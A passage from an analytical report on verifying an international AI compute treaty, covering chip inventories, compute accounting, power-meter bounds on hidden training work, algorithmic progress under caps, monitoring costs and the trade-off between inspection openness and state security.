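The 1.3 million missing H100e would be about 6 percent of the world's stock at the time. The Plan A team expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave 1.5 percent hidden, a quarter of that share. The team therefore assumes that declarations, inspections and rewards for informants would work far better than outside estimation does now. This is plausible because inspectors would have access that reporters and trade analysts lack, but no one has demonstrated it at this scale.

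An inventory also becomes less accurate as it ages. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 10 percent a month. At that pace, a register one month out of date would miss a tenth of the stock. With an update every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft, the true stock could be a third larger than the registered one just before each update (author's calculations). Inspectors could avoid this error by recording new chips at the factory.

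Rapid growth in the world's compute also shrinks old errors as a share of the total. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the smuggled chips already in China would have fallen from 3 percent of the world's compute to about 1 percent a year later. But like the old chips that worried Scher and colleagues, they could still be used to exceed a cap on a single training run.

Negotiators would also have to decide who declares a chip that is in one country but used by a company in another. Chinese companies legally rent many chips abroad, and Grunewald thinks these and the smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips. If each government declared only the chips on its own territory, Malaysia's register would include compute that China controls, and a limit on China's stock would not cover it.

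### Compute accounting

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what the chips were used for, and the usual proposal is compute accounting. The operator declares every job, and inspectors check that the declared jobs ran and compare the total computing declared with what the chips could have done in the same period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim as showing that too little unexplained computing remains for a violation.

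Inspectors could check the declared jobs without repeating all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that developers normally save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through training. Inspectors could randomly choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result. Researchers have tested this only in limited experiments, and no one has built a computer that rival governments would both trust with their most valuable models.

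Estimating what the chips could have done is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's compute twice a year, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as in the earlier estimate for hidden chips.

Three of the four inputs are easy to check. Peak speed is a property of the chip, inspectors can count the chips in a known building, and electricity meters show when the chips are running. The fourth, utilisation, is harder to check. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the programmers.

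An error in estimated utilisation can hide a violation. Suppose 10,000 H100e run for 30 days, and the operator declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP. At full speed the cluster could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilisation, they will conclude that the run took 97 percent of the month and find nothing suspicious. If the operator's software actually reached 50 percent, the run took only 78 percent of the month. In the remaining time the cluster could have performed another 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's cap (author's calculations).

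Inspectors can guard against hidden computation by assuming that every operator is highly efficient, but an honest operator with mediocre software then can't account for all its chip time and comes under suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests assuming the best utilisation achieved in practice, which for training is often around 50 percent, and helping slower operators to reach it. That help would transfer technology to a rival, though the rival's possible gain is limited because utilisation can't exceed 100 percent.

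### Repeated operations

The word "operation" also has two meanings in training. Model operations are those the training method requires, while hardware operations are those the chips perform. There are usually more hardware operations because chips repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

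A count of hardware operations includes repeated calculations, while a count of model operations leaves them out. Both counts are correct, but they differ by as much as a 50 percent overrun would. Repeating a calculation teaches the model nothing, so its ability depends on model operations, but sensors outside the chip respond to hardware operations. A cap on hardware operations would be easier to check from outside, but it would penalise developers who repeat calculations because they are short of memory. A cap on model operations would follow capability more closely, but inspectors would need to know how much repetition each run involved.

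Regulators have faced the same ambiguity. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that unclear technical rules could create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds, and proposes seven principles for a common standard. The EU's 30 percent margin would not cover the difference in the example if one company reported model operations and another reported hardware operations.

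The problem is smaller when a model is answering users' requests, because the chips then repeat almost no operations. For training, a treaty could set a maximum ratio of hardware operations to model operations. A ratio of 1 would remove the ambiguity, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, it would make training much less efficient.

Limits on communication between chips would avoid the need for counting. Large training runs need chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering text requests can run on a small group of chips. If inspectors could confirm that groups of, say, 128 chips had only slow connections to the rest of a data centre, they could conclude that the groups were not taking part in one large run, however many operations each performed. But the limits would block some lawful uses, such as models that handle video, and they might stop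 working if methods of training over slow connections improved.

### What a power meter can rule out

Inspectors could also estimate hardware operations from electricity use, since every operation uses energy. Readings from a meter on the power cable don't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tightly such a meter limits hidden work. It measures the quantity of computation, whereas their earlier paper on power patterns in data centres tried to recognise training.

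The energy that a chip uses over some period has three parts:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

Overhead is the power the chip draws regardless of its work, for example through current leakage. The meter records only the total. If all the other quantities were known exactly, subtraction would reveal any hidden operations. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values of the numbers, where in memory they are stored, and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter measures.

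Kimpson and colleagues therefore asked how much hidden work would be consistent with the meter reading if each unknown took the value least favourable to the inspectors. They express this upper bound as a share of machine capacity, the number of operations the chip could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. If the bound were 0.2, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to a fifth of that capacity from the meter reading. The bound can exceed 1 because a chip may run faster in another format.

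Kimpson and colleagues measured the unknowns on the A100, the Nvidia model that preceded the H100. Across 60 combinations of format, data and memory location, the number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the data values by a factor of 1.9, and memory location by 4 percent. They assume that inspectors can confirm the format of the declared work, but with 16-bit numbers the energy still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. With an allowance for meter error, overhead power could lie anywhere within a 41-watt range. The least energy they measured for an additional operation was 0.51 picojoules.

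These figures produce a simple formula. Let h be the share of capacity that the declared work fills. The uncertainty about the energy cost of declared work is 2.19 − 1.10 = 1.09 picojoules per operation, and dividing it by 0.51 gives 2.14. The 41-watt uncertainty in overhead adds 0.26. The hidden work that the energy reading cannot exclude, as a share of capacity, is then:

2.14 × h + 0.26

More declared work creates more uncertainty about energy, but it also leaves less time for anything else. On an A100, 8-bit operations run at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so the hidden work also cannot exceed:

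2 × (1 − h)

The limit on hidden work is the smaller of the two expressions. Both equal 1.16 when the declared work fills 42 percent of capacity. In the worst case, a power meter combined with a check on the number format can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in its declared format.

A real program may not be able to hide that much, because the calculation sets every unknown to its worst value at once. To test this, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs on a second A100. Each pair had one honest program and one with hidden work, and both used the same total energy. The largest amount they hid was 0.41 of capacity, while the declared work filled about 0.22, so the card performed almost three times the declared number of operations without drawing more power than an honest run. The true limit for their setup is between 0.41 and 1.16.

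### Information that narrows the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the bound would fall if inspectors knew more. It falls most if inspectors rerun the declared work on their own chips and measure the energy used. They then need to allow only for differences between their chips and the operator's, instead of the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Assuming a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, the bound drops from 1.16 to 0.34. That assumption is reasonable for identical chips, because three other A100s agreed with the original to within 2 or 3 percent. If the two sides used chips from different manufacturers, the difference might be 0.2 picojoules and the bound about 0.54.

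The bound drops that far only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation by up to about half. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than with the power meter and format check alone. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use. An antenna beside the chip might work, because circuits emit radio signals at their switching frequency.

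Inspectors can also lower the bound by making assumptions about the hidden work. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless work. When the researchers ran layers of a real language model, every layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If hidden work must resemble those layers, the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations, and the bound falls to 0.071. A chip that has been working throughout the period also cannot draw as little overhead power as one that has just been switched on. Excluding this cold state lowers the bound to 0.059.

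The 0.059 bound therefore holds only if inspectors know the declared format and the clock speed, their own chips closely match the operator's, the hidden work resembles two particular test programs, and the chip never cools down. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about overhead, so a trusted sensor that reported overhead directly would roughly halve the bound again, to 0.030.

These results come from only one model of chip in one computing cluster. The energy readings came from a sensor inside the chip, whereas inspectors would use an external meter that also picks up losses and perhaps cooling. A data centre contains thousands of chips that share power and cooling, and nobody has extended the calculation to that case. Kimpson and colleagues also could not vary the clock speed, so energy use could vary more than they measured. The bound for a real site could therefore be higher than 1.16.

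Other simplifications make the published bound too high. The calculation uses Nvidia's published peak speeds, but the speeds the researchers actually reached would give a bound of 0.91. It also uses only total energy, although moment-to-moment changes in power might reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports newer measurements from an H200, a successor to the H100, taken with separate current-sensing equipment.

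Records of data traffic could help where power measurements are not enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic entering and leaving a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if the data changes. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Like power metering, this method would not detect chips in undeclared buildings.

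*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP are too coarse to expose a covert project, and that inspectors need tamper-proof evidence about each job. The A100 results partly support this, because the bound fell mainly when inspectors knew what the declared work was. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, security features inside the chips might eventually leave the smallest errors, but rivals would first have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

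### Present accuracy beside the required accuracy

A bound of 0.059 does not necessarily meet a tolerance of 10 percent, because the bound is a share of everything the chips could have done, while the tolerance for a training run is a share of the cap. The cap may be a tiny fraction of what a large cluster can do. Ten thousand H100e can perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month at peak speed, and 5.9 percent of that is 1.5 × 10^24, or one and a half times MIRI's cap.

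The next table converts the bounds. For a limit on total use, the third column shows how much work the chips might have done for each unit declared. The last two columns give the largest cluster whose hidden work in a month would stay within 10 percent or 100 percent of a 10^24 FLOP cap on a single run. Hidden work equal to 100 percent of the cap would double a run already at the cap.

| What inspectors know besides total energy | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity | Possible work for each unit declared | Largest cluster for a 10 percent tolerance | Largest cluster for a 2x tolerance |
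|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of declared work | 1.16 | 3.8 | 34 H100e | 340 H100e |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.7 | 110 H100e | 1,100 H100e |
| Also that hidden work resembles the tested language-model layers | 0.071 | 1.15 | 550 H100e | 5,500 H100e |
| Also that the chip stayed warm | 0.059 | 1.12 | 660 H100e | 6,600 H100e |

(The second column comes from Kimpson and colleagues. The rest are the author's calculations, which assume that the A100 results apply to other chips and to whole clusters. The third column assumes that the declared work fills 40 percent of capacity.)

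For a limit on total use, a power meter and a format check would not meet even a 2x tolerance. Re-running the declared work would meet it if inspectors could confirm the clock speed. Even the strictest conditions narrowly miss a 10 percent tolerance. For a cap on single runs, the result depends on the size of the site. Under the strictest conditions, a power meter could meet a 10 percent tolerance at a small cluster, but a site with 100,000 H100e could hide work equal to 15 times the cap in a month. If hidden work could build up for a year instead of a month, the cluster sizes in the table would be 12 times smaller. To enforce a low cap at large sites, inspectors would therefore need evidence about individual jobs or limits on communication between chips.

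Error in the chip count can be measured against a treaty's limit on the total stock. Suppose a treaty limited China to 1.9 million H100e, the middle estimate of its stock at the end of 2025. The true stock could be 1.5 times that limit, according to Epoch AI's interval. If research speed grows as compute to the power 0.7, the earlier calculation for a six-month lead implies that negotiators could tolerate that overrun for one year but not for three. A 10 percent tolerance would allow up to 190,000 H100e above the limit. If China had declared none of its smuggled chips, inspectors would have to find about 70 percent of them to stay within that tolerance if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is right, and almost 90 percent if the top of its interval is right (author's calculations).

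## How better algorithms shift the tolerable error

Even if inspectors measure a training run perfectly, they learn only how many operations the chips performed. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, which changes how much an accounting error matters.

### Effective compute

Effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, measures how quickly a fixed cap loosens. If algorithmic efficiency is 1 for the methods in use when the treaty begins and grows 3.5-fold a year, the central estimate of Whitfill and colleagues, then after one year a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would have needed 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP with the original methods. The same run is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 4.3 × 10^25 after three (author's calculations).

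Better algorithms explain only part of this gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, attributes much of it to better training data, including text that other models generated for training.

### Accounting error in months

A state can double its effective compute by secretly doubling a run, or by waiting until its methods are twice as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and k is the overrun factor, the wait is:

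months of algorithmic progress = 12 × ln(k) / ln(a)

The time needed to catch up with a violator doesn't depend on how sensitive capability is to compute, because extra compute and better algorithms affect capability in the same way. With algorithmic efficiency improving 3.5-fold a year, a state that obeyed the cap and started with equally good methods would need about one month to match a violator that exceeded the cap by 10 percent, and 6.6 months to match one that used twice the cap.

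| Overrun factor | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.8 months | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 | 7.8 months | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20.5 months | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 68 months | 22 | 12 | 6.7 |

(Author's calculations.)

### How fast efficiency is growing

The table's columns span the range of serious estimates. Epoch AI collected published estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training, and their error ranges together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The article's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

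The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls. For each score, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far, then takes a weighted average of the lines to get the 60-fold figure. These lines often rest on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 240-million-fold gain if extended over a year.

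*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to get more data, and its main method gives an estimate of about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), quotes a lower guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Catch-up rates probably overstate how fast capability would rise under a cap, because developers who are catching up can distil a stronger model. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach but does not enable a higher one. If a treaty stopped everyone from training stronger models, developers could still distil existing ones, but they would eventually have no stronger model to distil.

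### Progress when experiments are capped

These rates all come from years when developers' compute grew rapidly. A treaty that capped experiments as well as final runs might slow progress, but the evidence is mixed.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each. About half would have been possible under a cap of either the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or eight H100s. Under MIRI's draft, a cluster of eight H100s would not have to be registered. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

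Those figures are probably too low for a typical innovation because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the work of closed laboratories such as OpenAI. Compute per innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level would start to hold researchers back.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Because its advantage grew with scale, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from applying a few old ones to larger runs, and a cap would end that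 kind of progress. By their reconstruction, two changes whose benefits grow with scale explain 88 percent of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, though, and their results were extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 while training compute grew little, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

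Suppose the treaty freezes experimental compute when efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year. Under the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.7 for experimental compute, efficiency would then grow 2.4-fold in the first year and tenfold in the first five years, compared with 525-fold over five years at the old pace. At the start of the treaty, other states could match a secret doubling of a run's compute in about nine months. After five years, they would need about four years (author's calculations).

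AI that speeds up research could undo the slowdown. On a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. If it passes 15 percent, algorithmic progress would speed up under a fixed cap, and both the slowdown above and the table of months would be wrong.

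### Whether small errors still matter

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, effective compute at the cap rises 43-fold in three years. Exceeding the cap by 10 percent raises that to 47-fold, so a 10 percent error looks small next to the growth from better algorithms.

Uncertainty about algorithms makes precise compute accounting less useful. Suppose inspectors know a state's algorithmic efficiency to within a factor of two and its compute to within 30 percent. If the errors are independent, they know its effective compute to within a factor of 2.1. Measuring the compute to within 10 percent would improve that only to 2.0 (author's calculation).

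The argument works if the parties worry about an absolute level of danger and do nothing to slow algorithmic progress, in which case a 10 percent overrun brings the danger forward by about a month. It fails if they worry about rivals getting ahead. Published methods help every state, so a state that secretly doubles its compute keeps its advantage over the others however far the field advances.

The opposite worry is that better algorithms use up the safety margin, so inspectors must measure more accurately or the treaty must lower the cap. If the dangerous level is m times the cap under the original methods, an undetected violator reaches it after:

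months until the margin is gone = 12 × ln(m/k) / ln(a)

| Largest missed overrun | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect measurement) | 68 months | 22 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 65 months | 21 | 11 |
| 1.3 | 60 months | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 48 months | 15 | 8 |

(Author's calculations for a tenfold margin.)

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, reducing the largest overrun that can go undetected from a factor of 2 to 1.1 gains the treaty about six months, but only once. Even with perfect measurement, a fixed cap would work for less than two years, so better accuracy cannot replace lowering the cap over time.

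A falling cap, however, requires better measurement, because a 10 percent tolerance allows fewer FLOP as the cap comes down. Under the strictest conditions of the power-meter study, inspectors could hold a cluster of up to 660 H100e to a 10 percent tolerance for a month at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the cap fell 3.5-fold a year to keep pace with algorithms, the largest such cluster would be 54 H100e after two years. Sixteen H100e, the most that a state could leave unregistered under MIRI's draft, could then reach the cap in 60 days at full speed instead of two years (author's calculations).

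### Later training that adds a lot for little compute

A cap on FLOP counts every operation as equally useful. That was roughly true when pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, but developers now rely much more on post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes.

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believe OpenAI built from GPT-4o by adding reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of hard science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. They thought that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

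A 10 percent tolerance would let a developer enlarge a whole training run by 10 percent, which lengthens a model's time horizon by about 5 percent. If the developer instead used that compute for reinforcement learning that the inspectors miss, it might turn an ordinary model into one that reasons. Ten percent of MIRI's cap is 10^23 FLOP, which is also the draft's entire limit on post-training.

Gains this large may not continue. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, which developers could not sustain for long. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites Grok 4, for which xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training without significantly improving performance. The first few percent of post-training compute appear far more valuable than later additions, so a small error does the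 most harm when it hides a first round of post-training.

Some counts omit other development work. Developers often train a reward model to grade another model's answers, and they also distil large "teacher" models into small "student" models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. According to the essay, a rule counting only the student's training would miss most of the compute that made it capable.

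More recent evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. A count of training FLOP would leave out all of that compute.

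### Running models for longer

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers through inference scaling, which means using more compute each time the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try many solutions. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more compute per task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. He suggests that with 10,000 times more compute per task, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained on 10^27.

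By that estimate, a state that obeyed the training cap could match a model trained on ten times the cap by using 10 to 125 times more compute per task (author's calculation). It could not do this for millions of users, but it could for a few important problems, such as finding a flaw in a rival's network. The method works best when someone can check the answer, and Ord notes that performance often stops improving after a few orders of magnitude of extra compute.

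*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that algorithmic gains alone make running models about three times more efficient each year. A limit on a country's chips therefore constrains the country less each year, even if it trains no new models.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect examples of AI systems that gained ability without more training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters performed as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini by using a new method of combining many attempts. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.

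Anyone can copy a tool of this kind once somebody publishes the design, whereas a rival who wants a larger model must pay for the training run. Governments may gain even more by giving a model classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

Training compute still matters. A violator can use the same tools and the same long reasoning with a larger model, so the advantage from an overrun remains. But if a treaty tolerates a 30 percent error in training compute, its drafters can't assume they know the capability it permits to within anything like 30 percent.

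### Revising the cap on a schedule

Negotiators could write regular reductions of the compute cap into the treaty. To offset 3.5-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 2.9 × 10^23 after one year, 8 × 10^22 after two and 2.3 × 10^22 after three. The last figure is close to the 10^22 FLOP threshold below which MIRI's draft requires no oversight.

The schedule would depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. If the treaty assumed 3.5-fold progress a year and the true rate were tenfold, effective compute at the cap would still grow 2.9-fold a year and use up a tenfold margin in 26 months (author's calculation). Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, which would have immediately put a 3.5-fold schedule about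 19 months behind.

Scher and colleagues prefer to let officials adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Under their draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, and a government that had just found a more efficient method would have good reason to block a lower cap.

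Their proposed restrictions on AI research would slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Supervised runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would interview the few people able to do the banned research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that researchers could move to countries outside the treaty and that states might refuse access to classified programmes. Interviews would reveal much less if AI systems could do the research.

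### Counting more compute, or counting it differently

A treaty could count all development compute, including synthetic data, reward models, teacher models and experiments. This would close several gaps, but the total would be much larger than any single run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. If other developers used a similar share, a cap on all development compute would have to be about ten times as high as a cap on the final run to permit the same model (author's calculation).

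Inspectors would also have to decide which model each experiment was for. A teacher model may have many students, and counting its full compute toward each would ban distillation from any existing model trained above the cap. Counting none of it would leave distillation as a way around the cap. If a state secretly distilled a foreign company's model, its own records would include none of the teacher's compute.

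Another option is to count each reinforcement learning operation as more than one pre-training operation. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about tenfold on some benchmarks. If a developer got that gain from reinforcement learning that used 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, each of those operations would have to count as 90 pre-training operations. Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so the same weight would put its total at 91 times its pre-training compute, although the extra training brought little improvement (author's calculations). No single weight fits both cases, and if the weights varied, a developer could relabel work to get a lower one.

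Ord mentions a simpler version with two thresholds, such as 10^26 FLOP for ordinary models and 10^24 for models trained to use a lot of compute per task. He concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes compute thresholds practical.

### Testing what models can do

Regulators could instead limit models' abilities and test each model with a generous budget for running it. The tests would capture the effects of better algorithms, data and post-training without anyone having to count them. But they come only after training, and a treaty cannot reliably undo a training run. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove it had deleted every copy.

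Tests also miss abilities that depend on later additions. Goemans and colleagues think developers can't anticipate every system that others will build around a model, and that outside testers can't judge what the model would do with classified data. They suggest estimating what a group with given resources could get the model to do within a given time, which is easier than finding the model's limit. Under a treaty, the most dangerous group might be the government that owns the model, and it would have a strong incentive to make the test results look reassuring.

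Tests can still help set the compute cap. MIRI's draft provides for evaluating lawful models that states train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If models trained with the same compute scored higher each year, the technical body could measure how fast algorithms were improving and lower the cap accordingly. The measurement would cover only the methods that states chose to use in supervised runs, so a state could hold back a better secret method.

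## What tighter monitoring costs and when it is worth paying for

Inspectors could reduce most of the errors described so far if governments paid for better instruments and allowed more access. Tighter monitoring would also slow computers down, expose secrets and cause disputes over false alarms. Rival governments may object more to exposing their secrets than to the expense.

### Equipment, staff and lost computing

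Monitoring equipment looks cheap compared with the chips it would monitor. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, estimated that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. His two estimates are consistent: the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that almost $1 trillion is going into data centres worldwide, and 0.1 to 1 percent of that is about $1 billion to $10 billion (author's calculation).

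Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets a similar target. Equipment added to existing sites should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, because companies and politicians would resist anything more expensive. Nobody has yet built such a system at scale, so these figures are untested. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that by the Plan A team's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

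Delays could cost owners more than the monitoring equipment would. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre over $500 million, more than 5 percent of its value. At that rate, a ten-week wait for inspectors would cost about as much as Kokotajlo's highest estimate for the equipment (author's calculation).

Staff costs are harder to find. Cankaya wants to automate inspection wherever possible, but the design still needs people to watch who enters a site, guard its perimeter and check the equipment at random. If a treaty covered 1,000 sites with 20 people each, at $200,000 a person, wages would total $4 billion a year (author's illustration).

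The largest financial cost may be lost computing. Inspectors who check a job by re-running it need the same result both times, but ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee that, because chips may carry out operations in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that software with repeatable results runs about 5 percent slower, while DeepSeek reports only a minimal slowdown. Losing 5 percent of a $1 trillion stock of data centres would waste $50 billion, five times the highest estimate for the equipment (author's calculation).

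### Disputes over false alarms

A check can fail because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. According to Cankaya, the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but a cheater can hide behind technical excuses if inspectors routinely accept them. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more to the inspectors, that always ends in a finding of either error or malice.

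The cost of investigating false alarms is modest unless a dispute drags on. In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters that produce about 600 false alarms a year, investigations at $1 million each would cost $600 million a year (author's illustration). A dispute like the one at Tokai, where the operator spent $100 million to explain missing plutonium, would add a sixth to that. No estimate covers the political damage from a false accusation between nuclear powers.

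### Why openness can threaten security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom escape arms races through full inspections because inspectors learn about more than compliance. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows the visitors how to attack the base. This gives even a state that intends to comply a reason to keep inspectors out, although arms are not inherently hard to observe.

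In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. A deal has to be open enough that the first state expects its cheating to come to light. It must also be closed enough that the second state would not rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more effectively. A deal with inspections is possible only if:

lowest openness that deters cheating ≤ highest openness that is safe to allow

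The lower limit on monitoring rises when a state could arm quickly or when a successful violation would greatly shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero. The upper limit falls when other secrets are close to what the treaty covers.

In this model, the side effects of monitoring block agreements. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, even if one could arm fast and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slow state would be no worse off after a violation than without a treaty, and both would save the cost of arming in the meantime.

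Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections' failure to reassure Washington contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

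By this argument, rivals will agree most easily to limits that each can check on its own. Analysts can find most AI facilities above about 10,000 H100e from outside if nobody hides them, so a limit on the number of large data centres resembles the interwar limits on warships. A limit on the FLOP in each training run is much more like a limit on what happens inside a weapons factory.

The power-meter experiments show how the two requirements conflict. A meter reveals little about an operator's business but cannot rule out a great deal of hidden work. Re-running the declared work can put a much tighter bound on hidden work, but someone has to handle the code and data. Tightening the tolerance from 2x to 10 percent raises the minimum openness needed to deter cheating but does not change the maximum openness that is safe. Two governments may therefore be able to agree on a 2x tolerance but not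 on a 10 percent one.

Private companies own many AI data centres, which makes monitoring easier because few military secrets lie nearby. But the same chips can serve an intelligence agency and train a commercial model on the same day. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They are pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons but more hopeful about rules for data centres, which they think governments could verify within a few years if they invested seriously in the equipment.

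### Checking the work without seeing it

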